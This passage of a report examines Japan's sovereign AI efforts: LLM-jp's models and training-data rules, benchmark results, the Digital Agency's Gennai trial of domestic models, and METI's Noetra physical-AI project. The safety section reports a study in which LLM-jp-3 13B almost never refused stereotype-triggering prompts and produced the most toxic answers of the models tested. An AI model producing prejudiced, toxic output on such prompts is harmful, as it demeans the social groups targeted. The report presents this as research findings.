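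When GENIAC's support ended in August 2024, the team had completed about a sixth of the final training run. The education ministry paid for the rest, which ran on Sakura Internet's machines. NII's *A Fully Open Large Language Model with Approximately 172 Billion Parameters*, from December 2024, reports a score of 0.613 on llm-jp-eval, the consortium's own collection of Japanese tests, against 0.590 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5. On GENIAC's evaluation, the model scored 0.669 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.653.

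The consortium had shown that it could finish and document a training run of this size. But GPT-3.5 was two years old by then, and the project had forecast a result close to GPT-4's. A shortage of data is probably one reason for the modest result. The model trained on 2.1 trillion tokens, or about 12 per parameter, while the rule of thumb LLM-jp had used for its first model calls for about 20. The model was also less open than its description suggests, because LLM-jp requires approval for access to the base model and restricts redistribution and certain uses.

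### LLM-jp-4: smaller models, more data

The consortium trained its next generation of much smaller models on much more text. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two, which NII released in April 2026. One is a dense model, which uses all of its 8.6 billion parameters to process every token. The other, LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B, is a mixture-of-experts model like Rakuten AI 3.0. Each of its layers contains 128 small networks, called experts, and a router that picks eight of them for each token. The model must hold all 32.1 billion parameters in memory but uses only 3.8 billion of them for each token, so it needs much less processing power than a dense model of the same size.

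The dense model follows the design of Meta's Llama 2, and the other follows that of Alibaba's Qwen3, because existing software supports both designs. Both models' parameters are new. LLM-jp has published its training settings, so outsiders don't have to guess whether it borrowed more than the designs, as they did with Rakuten AI 3.0.

The amount of training follows directly from the settings. In the first phase, the 8-billion model took 3,000,000 steps, each on a batch of 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens:

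3,000,000 × 512 × 4,096 ≈ 6.3 trillion tokens

The mixture-of-experts model took half as many steps with batches twice as large, so it trained on the same amount of text. In trials, the team had found that smaller batches produced a better model from a given amount of text. Batches of 256 did better still but left too much of the computer cluster idle.

A second phase, with more mathematics and code, added 4.2 trillion tokens. Mid-training then added 1.26 trillion, half from the earlier mixture and half from questions with worked answers. During mid-training, the team also extended the models' context window from about 4,000 tokens to 65,000. The total is about 11.7 trillion training tokens for each model, or nearly 1,400 per parameter for the dense model.

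By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the dense model needed less than a third of the compute of the 172-billion-parameter model, and the mixture-of-experts model needed about an eighth, counting only its active parameters. LLM-jp trained both on ABCI 3.0 with funding from the education ministry. This moved its training from an American cloud to a Japanese public supercomputer, which still uses Nvidia chips.

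### Which data the consortium allows itself

The LLM-jp consortium gives every dataset one of five release levels. It may use L1 data for any purpose, including training, display in a search system and redistribution. L2 rules out redistribution, and L3 also rules out display in search results. The consortium may use LX data only to train models for internal experiments, and it may not use LZ data at all. It trained the public LLM-jp-4 models only on L1, L2 and L3 data.

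Nearly all the pre-training text is L1. The exceptions, a web corpus from the National Institute for Japanese Language and Linguistics (L2) and a collection of news (L3), make up about 1.4% of the first-phase mixture. Outsiders can't simply download either source, and NII obtained the web corpus through a joint research agreement. The models are therefore harder to reproduce exactly than the consortium's principles suggest, but a close copy is possible.

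Developers often use an existing AI model to select, rewrite or generate training text. LLM-jp has a stricter rule for such data, accepting it only if the model has an open-source licence compatible with LLM-jp's own release plans. This excludes data made with OpenAI's proprietary GPT models and Anthropic's Claude, whose terms restrict the use of their outputs to build competitors. It also excludes data made with Meta's Llama, whose licences impose naming rules and require a separate agreement above a certain number of users. The rule applies even when the dataset's own licence is permissive.

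The rule excluded two valuable English corpora, so the team rebuilt them. The first, FineWeb-Edu, contains web pages with high educational value. Its makers had used a Llama model to grade a sample of 450,000 pages, then trained a small classifier to predict the grades. Liu and colleagues regraded the same pages with Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, using the same instructions. They trained a new classifier on these grades and ran it over 24.5 billion pages, which took about a day and a half on 128 Nvidia H200 chips.

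The second corpus, MegaMath-Web-Pro-Max, consists of mathematical web pages that Llama had selected and rewritten. The team used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b in place of Llama. The new version has more documents than the original (83 million against 69 million) but fewer tokens (67.4 billion against 79.4 billion). Of five changes the team tested for the second phase, adding this corpus was the only one with a clear benefit.

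### How much of the training text is Japanese?

If the team had drawn on all its sources in proportion to their size, the mixture would have been 91.1% English and only 3.5% Japanese. To raise the Japanese share, it gave each source a sampling weight of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. Japanese patents, for example, contain 60.8 billion tokens and have a weight of 8, so they count as 486 billion. Large Japanese web collections have a weight of 4, while the 8.9 trillion tokens of English web text with the lowest educational scores have a weight of 0. Applying the weights to every source in the first phase gives these totals:

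| Text | Tokens before weighting | Tokens after weighting | Share of mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 645 billion | 3,423 billion | 15.7% |
| English | 17,414 billion | 16,014 billion | 73.3% |
| Program code | 225 billion | 1,798 billion | 8.2% |
| Chinese and Korean | 616 billion | 623 billion | 2.9% |

The weights set each source's share of the training data, not how many times it was repeated. The first phase used 6.3 trillion of the 21.9 trillion weighted tokens, so the models went through a source with a weight of 4 only slightly more than once. About 1 trillion of the tokens used in this phase were Japanese. In the second phase, extra mathematics and code reduced the Japanese share to about 14%, slightly below the share of code.

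The 172-billion model had also trained on about 1 trillion Japanese tokens, nearly half its total. LLM-jp-4 used about 1.6 trillion Japanese tokens in pre-training, so most of the text added since 2024 is in English or code. The consortium has collected Japanese text as broadly as it could and little remains to add, so a sovereign Japanese model of this kind still has to be trained mostly on foreign text.

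### Results

| Model | llm-jp-eval, Japanese (0–1) | llm-jp-eval, English (0–1) | MT-Bench, Japanese (1–10) | MT-Bench, English (1–10) | AnswerCarefully, safety (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp-4 8B | 0.590 | 0.634 | 7.54 | 7.79 | 3.69 |
| LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B | 0.605 | 0.650 | 7.82 | 7.86 | 3.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.608 | 0.714 | 7.14 | 7.69 | – |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.604 | 0.704 | 7.33 | 7.85 | 3.55 |
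| GPT-4o | – | – | 7.29 | 7.69 | 4.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | – | – | 8.87 | 8.89 | 4.43 |

The llm-jp-eval scores come from questions with fixed answers. GPT-5.4 graded the replies in MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and AnswerCarefully, a Japanese safety test. The scores on these two tests for LLM-jp-4, gpt-oss-20b and GPT-5.4 are for medium reasoning effort. Qwen3-8B's MT-Bench scores are from NII's *Release of New Japanese LLMs* (2026).

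LLM-jp-4 is a large improvement on the consortium's previous flagship, which scored 0.307 on the Japanese tests and 0.354 on the English ones. It is now level with small open models from Alibaba and OpenAI in Japanese but trails them in English, especially on hard science and mathematics. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the mixture-of-experts model scored 0.520, against 0.560 for Qwen3-8B and 0.670 for gpt-oss-20b. It also scored below both on AIME, an American mathematics competition. Part of the gap may be because LLM-jp did not use reinforcement learning, which many leading developers rely on to improve reasoning.

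NII announced that the models surpassed GPT-4o, which they did on MT-Bench. But GPT-4o was clearly ahead on safety and on 400 Japanese questions written by people, where it scored 4.07 out of 5 and the mixture-of-experts model scored 3.61. GPT-5.4, which came out a month before LLM-jp-4, is far ahead on every test they shared. Its lead may be somewhat inflated because it graded its own answers, but LLM-jp-4 was trained using the judgements of another OpenAI model, so an OpenAI grader may favour its style too.

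The consortium has since reported higher scores, 8.00 in Japanese and 8.24 in English, for a dense model with 33 billion parameters. LLM-jp's *Models / Corpus / Tools* also lists newer 4.1 versions of all three sizes.

### Safety in Japanese

On AnswerCarefully, LLM-jp-4 did slightly better than gpt-oss-20b but worse than GPT-4o. Safety data made up a very small part of its training. In the last stage, the team trained the 8-billion-parameter model on 154,561 pairs of better and worse answers, fewer than 1,200 of which came from the safety dataset.

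An outside study of an earlier model, LLM-jp-3 13B, gives more reason for concern. *Analyzing the Safety of Japanese Large Language Models in Stereotype-Triggering Prompts* (Nakanishi, Sano and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 3,612 prompts, which combined 301 social groups with 12 Japanese sentence patterns such as "Why are … so" and "Say something harmful about …". LLM-jp-3 13B refused to answer 0.3% of the time, compared with 12.2% for Google's Gemma 2 27B and 29.3% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B.

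LLM-jp's low refusal rate matters more because its answers were also the most toxic of the three models', according to an automatic scoring tool. They were also more often negative in tone. Although LLM-jp was trained with particular attention to Japanese, it handled prejudice in Japanese worse than the American and Chinese models did.

The study can't establish whether the model's language was the cause, because Nakanishi and colleagues tested only one model per language, and LLM-jp's had the lowest general scores of the three. They also used the first fine-tuned version of LLM-jp's model, and a later version was significantly safer, according to NII's *Release of LLM-jp-3 Series Instruct2 and Instruct3*. The 0.3% figure therefore can't be assumed to hold for LLM-jp-4. Checking it would require repeating the experiment, because AnswerCarefully's 336 questions are not designed to compare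 social groups.

### Foreign teachers

Liu and colleagues call LLM-jp-4 a sovereign model. They argue that reliance on a few foreign developers limits a country's ability to build AI for its own needs, and that secrecy prevents outsiders from finding out where a model's abilities and biases come from. Publishing the whole process addresses both problems. If NII stopped work, a Japanese company or university could continue from its data and code, which is not possible with NTT's tsuzumi or NEC's cotomi. But foreign competitors can use the same material, so openness does not advance METI's other aim of making Japan indispensable to others.

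The consortium relied partly on outside models to train LLM-jp-4. Qwen3's grades determined which English web pages the models trained on. Text that gpt-oss-120b wrote or rewrote makes up about 3% of the pre-training and mid-training data, measured by sampling weight. gpt-oss-120b had much more influence on fine-tuning, where the models learn how to reason and answer.

For most of the fine-tuning questions, gpt-oss-120b wrote both the reasoning and the answer. It then graded the results on five criteria, and the team kept only those with full marks on all five. It wrote new answers for ichikara-instruction, a Japanese dataset whose original answers came from people. The main exception was AnswerCarefully, where the team kept the original safety answers and had gpt-oss-120b add only the reasoning. In the last stage, LLM-jp-4 produced four answers to each question, gpt-oss-120b scored them,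 and the team trained the model to prefer the best to the worst.

The team accepts this because its rule concerns licences and reproducibility, not where a model was made. The rule allows OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b but not GPT-4o, because anyone can download gpt-oss-120b, repeat the process and publish the results. The LLM-jp team has already replaced Llama with Qwen3 and gpt-oss-120b in the two English corpora, and it could switch models again, as Preferred Networks could for PLaMo's synthetic data.

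Using gpt-oss-120b as the grader addresses the worry that a foreign company could cut Japan off, but it addresses the consortium's original worry about culture less well. Where a grader was developed hardly matters for a mathematics problem, but for advice, manners or a sensitive question about Japanese society, the training rewards responses that an American model rates as helpful. LLM-jp could use a Japanese grader, but it would need one at least as capable as gpt-oss-120b to avoid losing quality.

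### Why there are no restrictions on use

LLM-jp-4 uses the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and modification and forbids no particular application. Liu and colleagues doubt that a licence can prevent misuse, since people who intend harm may ignore it. Vague prohibitions mainly burden people who try to obey them, because they have to work out whether their project is permitted and may abandon useful research. Custom licences also create legal costs for companies. The team still holds users responsible for obeying the law, respecting other people's rights and checking a model's answers before relying on them. On its release page, LLM-jp asks businesses to follow the government's AI guidelines of December 2025.

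The argument is convincing for the current models, because anyone wanting to misuse them could already download Qwen3 or gpt-oss, which are about as capable. But it doesn't account for the fact that restrictions give a developer legal grounds to act against a company that breaks them openly. It will also be harder to make for stronger models. In April 2026 NII was developing one with 332 billion parameters, 31 billion of them active at a time, for release by March 2027.

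## The government as customer and main funder: the Gennai trial and Noetra

Grants help developers build models but don't bring them customers. In 2026 the Digital Agency, which leads the Japanese government's use of IT, began having civil servants try domestic models as a step towards buying them. Meanwhile, METI funded a new company called Noetra to build one large model for robots and factories, giving it far more money than GENIAC had ever spent.

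### An office assistant that runs on Claude

Gennai is the government's generative AI platform for civil servants. The Digital Agency built it in 2025 for its own staff of about 1,200. In May 2026 it began a trial for about 180,000 people across all ministries, and by the end of that month 100,000 of them had access, according to the agency. They can use Gennai to draft and summarise documents, transcribe meetings or search past answers to parliament.

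The chat function ran on American models, namely Amazon's Nova Lite and several versions of Anthropic's Claude. The main domestic exception was Preferred Networks' translation model, added to the platform in December 2025. The agency wants to change this balance. It hopes that regular government purchases will give Japanese developers steady demand, that feedback from officials will improve their models, and that private investors will follow.

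The Digital Agency invited developers to apply between December 2025 and January 2026. It required a model developed in Japan that could run inside the Government Cloud, the group of cloud services that the state has approved for its own systems. Applicants had to compare their model with leading foreign ones, explain how they kept pirated material out of the training data, and supply the model free of charge until March 2027. They also had to state whether they had trained it from scratch or built it on another model. Rakuten did not disclose this when it announced Rakuten AI 3.0.

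The agency then put 50 questions to each model in an online session, where the company saw them for the first time. Some were traps, such as a request for the main points of a "Tokyo Digital Security Treaty" of 2018, which does not exist, and a question about which nationality is the laziest. Others covered administrative law, Japanese grammar and the Meiji Restoration. Each company got a different random selection so that applicants could not warn each other, but this makes their results harder to compare.

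The agency selected seven companies' models in March 2026 and signed contracts with five of the companies in May: NTT Data (tsuzumi 2), SoftBank (Sarashina3 mini), NEC (cotomi v3), Fujitsu (Takane 32B) and Preferred Networks (PLaMo 2.0 Prime). Customer Cloud and ELYZA, which adapts foreign models, dropped out in between. Of the five remaining models, only Takane is known to have a foreign co-developer.

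Tsuzumi 2, Takane and PLaMo run on SAKURA Cloud, the only Japanese-developed service in the Government Cloud. Its owner, Sakura Internet, met the last technical requirements on 27 March 2026, according to eWEEK's *Japan Tests Domestic LLMs Against Claude and Amazon Nova* (2026). The government is therefore testing these three Japanese models on a Japanese cloud, a combination that GENIAC has never required.

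### What a blind vote can measure

The agency scheduled several rounds of blind tests for September to November 2026. Staff at the agency and several ministries see unlabelled answers from different models in random order and choose the one they prefer. The tests compare the three domestic models on SAKURA Cloud with the foreign models already on Gennai.

Hiding the names prevents officials from voting for a famous brand or out of patriotism. It also helps with a possible conflict of interest, since NTT Data both supplies tsuzumi 2 and has a contract to develop Gennai's web application.

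But as eWEEK pointed out in August, a preferred answer is not necessarily accurate. An official who asks about an unfamiliar law may choose a fluent answer that is wrong. This could inflate the score of a model like PLaMo, which does better at Japanese writing than at general knowledge. A win over Nova Lite, a small and cheap model, would also mean much less than a win over Claude Sonnet 4.6. At the time of eWEEK's article, the agency had not published the number of voters, the mix of tasks, or its methods for counting errors and costs.

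The test may also be out of date before anyone reads the results. It uses PLaMo 2.0 Prime, but Preferred Networks released PLaMo 3.0 Prime in June. Gennai is also moving beyond chat. In September the Digital Agency announced plans to add AI agents around October, in an environment it compares to Anthropic's Claude Code and Claude Cowork. These agents would work through dozens or hundreds of steps, reading files, searching the web and running code. Voting on single answers is a weak test of whether a domestic model could do this work.

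The agency promised to publish a summary of the results in winter 2026. None appears to have come out by early December, so it is too early to say how well the domestic models performed.

### What a government contract would be worth

A good result in the trial does not guarantee that the government will buy a model. The agency planned to open a new call in November 2026, run another evaluation and then choose the models that the government will pay for from April 2027. The trial will help the agency decide how to judge the models.

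The agency chooses models on performance, whether they are Japanese or foreign, but also promotes domestic ones, according to its September slides. These principles conflict if Claude performs best. The government's digital policy plan, which the Digital Agency quotes, suggests a way to reconcile them. It defines AI sovereignty partly as the ability to replace a supplier and to keep working if one cuts Japan off. In the fiscal year beginning April 2027, the government intends to start developing a system that sends each task to a suitable model and can switch to another if a supplier fails or withdraws. With such a system, a domestic model would only have to be good enough to take over.

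That is a sensible security policy, but domestic models used as a backup would earn little money. Even if the government paid ¥1,000 per person per month for them, 180,000 users would bring in about ¥2.2 billion a year, somewhat more than the estimated compute cost of one PLaMo-100B training run in 2024. Several suppliers would have to share that revenue.

The platform's design also weakens one argument for domestic models. The agency is collecting more than 18 million pages of documents for Gennai to search, including the official gazette since 1947, so a foreign model that can look up the relevant law there doesn't need to have learned it in training.

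Local government is a larger market, with about 2.8 million employees. The agency published part of Gennai's code in April 2026 so that local authorities can build similar systems, and it plans to add a template for running models on Sakura Internet's cloud around February 2027. A company like Preferred Networks may benefit most from a Gennai contract by being able to show the contract to these authorities when bidding for their work.

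### Noetra and its 44 investors

Purchases on this scale can't finance a large new model, so METI is paying for one directly. On 30 June 2026 it announced ¥387.3 billion for a project led by Noetra, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project* (2026). The project is to build a multimodal model as a base for "physical AI". The model will handle images, video and sound as well as text. Physical AI perceives and acts in the real world through robots, vehicles and factory machines.

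Noetra was founded in 2026 under a name that translates as Japan AI Foundation Model Development. Its core members are SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda. Its president, Hironobu Tamba, came from SoftBank and calls the company a "last chance" for Japan (Stan, 2026, *Noetra's CEO calls his robot AI startup a 'last chance' for Japan*).

Honda's launch statement, *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model*, gives the number of investors as 44. They include the robot makers Fanuc and Yaskawa, steelmakers, insurers and the three largest banks. Many of Japan's model developers have also invested, among them Preferred Networks, Fujitsu, Rakuten and Sakana AI. NTT is not among the 42 companies the statement lists.

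Noetra's engineers are mostly on secondment from its core members, Preferred Networks and the public research institute AIST. Preferred Networks also invests in Noetra and contributes expertise in robotics and language models, as it explains in *PFN to Participate in Noetra's Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model Project* (2026).

AIST is also an official member of the project. NEDO's selection list, *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」実施予定先一覧*, shows a single project with Noetra and AIST as its two members, although MLex's *Japan launches advanced AI model project for physical AI* (2026) describes them as separate research teams, which could suggest a competition. Noetra develops the models, while AIST studies new designs and methods with 13 research institutions, including Oxford, Cambridge and the Institute of Science Tokyo, according to yam News' *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！*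 (2026).

### The roadmap

Noetra plans to develop three kinds of model:

| Target date | Model | Intended abilities |
|---|---|---|
| From fiscal 2026 (to March 2027) | Reasoning model | Japanese, logic, following instructions; a base for AI agents |
| By fiscal 2028 (to March 2029) | Omni-modal model | Text, images, video and sound in one model |
| By fiscal 2030 (to March 2031) | "Real-world native" AI | Space and physical properties, for use in robots and factories |

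METI's *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業 効果検証シナリオ（初版）* (2026) sets a modest first target: a model about as capable as the open ones that Japanese companies already use. Companies can download those for free from Alibaba or OpenAI, so at first the funding will add only the control that comes with having trained the model.

The later models matter more to METI's plan. A maker of welding robots, for example, could train Noetra's model further on its own data. It could also use the model to generate artificial training examples, such as video of rare faults, for a smaller model that runs inside the robot. NEDO wants the 2029 model to be good enough to generate such examples.

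There has been little public news of Noetra since its launch in July, and no sign yet of a first model. One of its investors, Sakana AI, has since started work on Sawara. Faisal reports that Sakana's David Ha sees physical AI and manufacturing as long-term uses for Sawara. It could therefore compete with the Noetra model that Sakana is helping to finance.

### How METI can stop paying

The government may spend up to ¥1 trillion over five years, with payments after the first year tied to progress, according to Chen's *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative* (2026). The first contract runs only until March 2028, according to NEDO's guidelines for applicants, *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」の公募要領* (2026).

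METI plans quarterly check-ins at which the project can change direction as the technology changes. It also plans "stage gates", at which outside experts judge the results and decide whether to approve the next year's budget, first when METI requests the money and again before it pays. NEDO can reduce the budget or end the project.

How strict the reviews are will depend on the targets. In April 2026 METI had not yet set any for the models' performance, though it required Noetra to release at least one model a year. METI also wants 80% of the state-supported Japanese companies that put physical AI into practice to use Noetra's model by fiscal 2030. The ministry could reach that figure by favouring applicants for support who use the model, even if other companies avoid it.

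### From many small grants to one large project

| | GENIAC's compute cycles | Noetra project |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | About ¥29 billion for cycles 1, 3 and 4 | ¥387.3 billion in fiscal 2026; up to about ¥1 trillion in all |
| Projects | 70 | 1 |
| State's share of costs | Usually half or two thirds | All |
| Usual length | About six months | Five years, with reviews |
| Who owns the results | The recipients | NEDO, for Noetra's models |
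| Duty to release models | None | Trained parameters, to developers in Japan |

Noetra's first-year budget is about 13 times what GENIAC made available in the three cycles with published totals. If cycle 2 cost another ¥10 billion, the ratio would still be about ten. These figures leave out GENIAC's prizes and its separate grants for data and robotics.

NEDO's *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」基本計画*, the project's basic plan, explains why METI changed its approach. Many Japanese models for particular industries are still built on foreign ones. NEDO worries that the foreign developers' business plans and their countries' energy situations will then determine how much electricity Japanese AI uses. This matters more in Japan than in the United States because Japan imports most of its energy.

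NEDO says it is paying the full cost because no Japanese company could easily afford enough chips on its own and because the market for a domestic general model is hard to predict. Demand could depend, for example, on whether a foreign government extends its export controls to AI models. The project resembles insurance, since Japan would need a replacement at once if it lost access to American and Chinese models, but companies may have little reason to switch to Noetra's while those models remain available.

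GENIAC continues alongside Noetra. In METI's plan, Noetra supplies the general model and GENIAC's recipients build models for particular industries. But METI was inviting bids for GENIAC's robot models in May 2026, years before Noetra's robot model is due. The winning teams will have to start from another model, quite possibly a foreign one, and may not want to switch to Noetra's later.

### Should Japan bet on one team?

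NEDO required each bid to cover the whole programme, from language to robots, and gave applicants 29 days to apply. Few groups other than a consortium of large companies could have met both requirements.

NEDO answers the charge of favouritism with its terms on ownership. Under normal Japanese rules, a company keeps the intellectual property from research that the state commissions. Here NEDO keeps the rights to Noetra's models, because it wants many companies to use them as shared infrastructure. Noetra must also release the trained parameters while the project is still running, according to NEDO's *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業*. The release is for developers in Japan, so foreign competitors, who can freely download LLM-jp-4, won't be able to do the same with Noetra's models.

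These terms keep Noetra's rivals from being shut out of the results, but the programme is still exposed if Noetra makes a bad technical choice. LLM-jp lost two large training runs to one wrong setting, and GENIAC could survive a failure like that because other teams were also at work. Noetra also borrows engineers from companies that train their own models, so it may weaken those alternatives. NEDO's guidelines reduce the risk somewhat by favouring a team that publishes its progress and lets outside experts join midway.

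In a separate document, NEDO describes the future of physical AI as extremely uncertain and the technology's progress as fast and discontinuous, so it is commissioning outside research to monitor the field and Noetra's progress. This uncertainty is a good reason to review the project often, but it would also have been a good reason to fund two smaller teams for the first year and compare them.

### Robots instead of chatbots

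METI chose physical AI because it believes Japan has an advantage there. American and Chinese companies trained their chatbots largely on web text, which anyone can collect. Japanese manufacturers have decades of factory records on heat, vibration and tool wear, most of which are not online, and many would hesitate to give them to a foreign AI company. The government wants Japan to win more than 30% of the world market for AI robots by 2040, which METI estimates at about ¥20 trillion in sales. It also wants 10 million AI robots at work by then, according to CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026).

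Noetra must first build a capable language model, as chatbot developers do, because a robot needs one to follow spoken instructions and plan its work. It will therefore face the same problems as earlier developers, including the shortage of Japanese text and foreign models' lead in general knowledge.

The data advantage is also only potential. Noetra's list includes the robot makers Fanuc, Yaskawa and Kawasaki Heavy Industries and the machine tool makers DMG Mori, Okuma and Yamazaki Mazak, but each has reason to keep its best data from the others. SoftBank's chief executive, Junichi Miyakawa, expects Noetra to enable companies to use such data securely within Japan. If Noetra can't persuade competitors to contribute data, the project will lose much of its reason for focusing on robots.

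### Nvidia's chips, from June 2028

Noetra plans a computing centre in Sakai, near Osaka, with about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs. The centre will also use 13,750 of Nvidia's Vera processors and its ready-made server racks, according to Verdict. By comparison, applicants to GENIAC's first call could request at most 100 servers, or 800 GPUs.

Construction is due to begin in April 2027 and operation in June 2028. But Noetra's first contract ends in March 2028, so reviewers will have to decide whether to continue before the main machine has trained anything. The omni-modal model is due only nine months after the machine starts. Nvidia usually releases new chips every year or two, so Rubin will probably no longer be its latest design by then.

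Noetra can start without the Sakai centre by using Japanese providers' computers, and SoftBank has promised to supply infrastructure. That should be enough for the first reasoning model, since LLM-jp trained useful models on a shared public supercomputer. Training on video and sensor data takes much more compute, so any delay in Sakai would threaten the later models more.

Noetra's dependence on Nvidia is harder to answer. NEDO cites foreign export controls as a reason to build a Japanese model, but American controls could also block the chips Noetra needs to train it. The risk is greatest before delivery. Once the machines are in Sakai, Noetra can keep using them even if relations with the United States worsen, whereas it could lose access to servers rented from Amazon or Google. It would still need Nvidia for spare parts, software updates and the next generation of chips.

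Buying the chips will not increase Japan's official digital deficit, which counts services but not hardware. But much of the money will still go to an American supplier, Nvidia, which will profit whether or not Noetra's models succeed. At the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called Japan's factory data a national treasure and said that the infrastructure for physical AI should be built in Japan, yam News reports.

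Japan has no ready substitute. Preferred Networks' own MN-Core chips handled only part of the training for its finance model. METI could reduce the dependence by having Noetra also test its models on MN-Core, starting with running finished models, which takes less computing power than training them.
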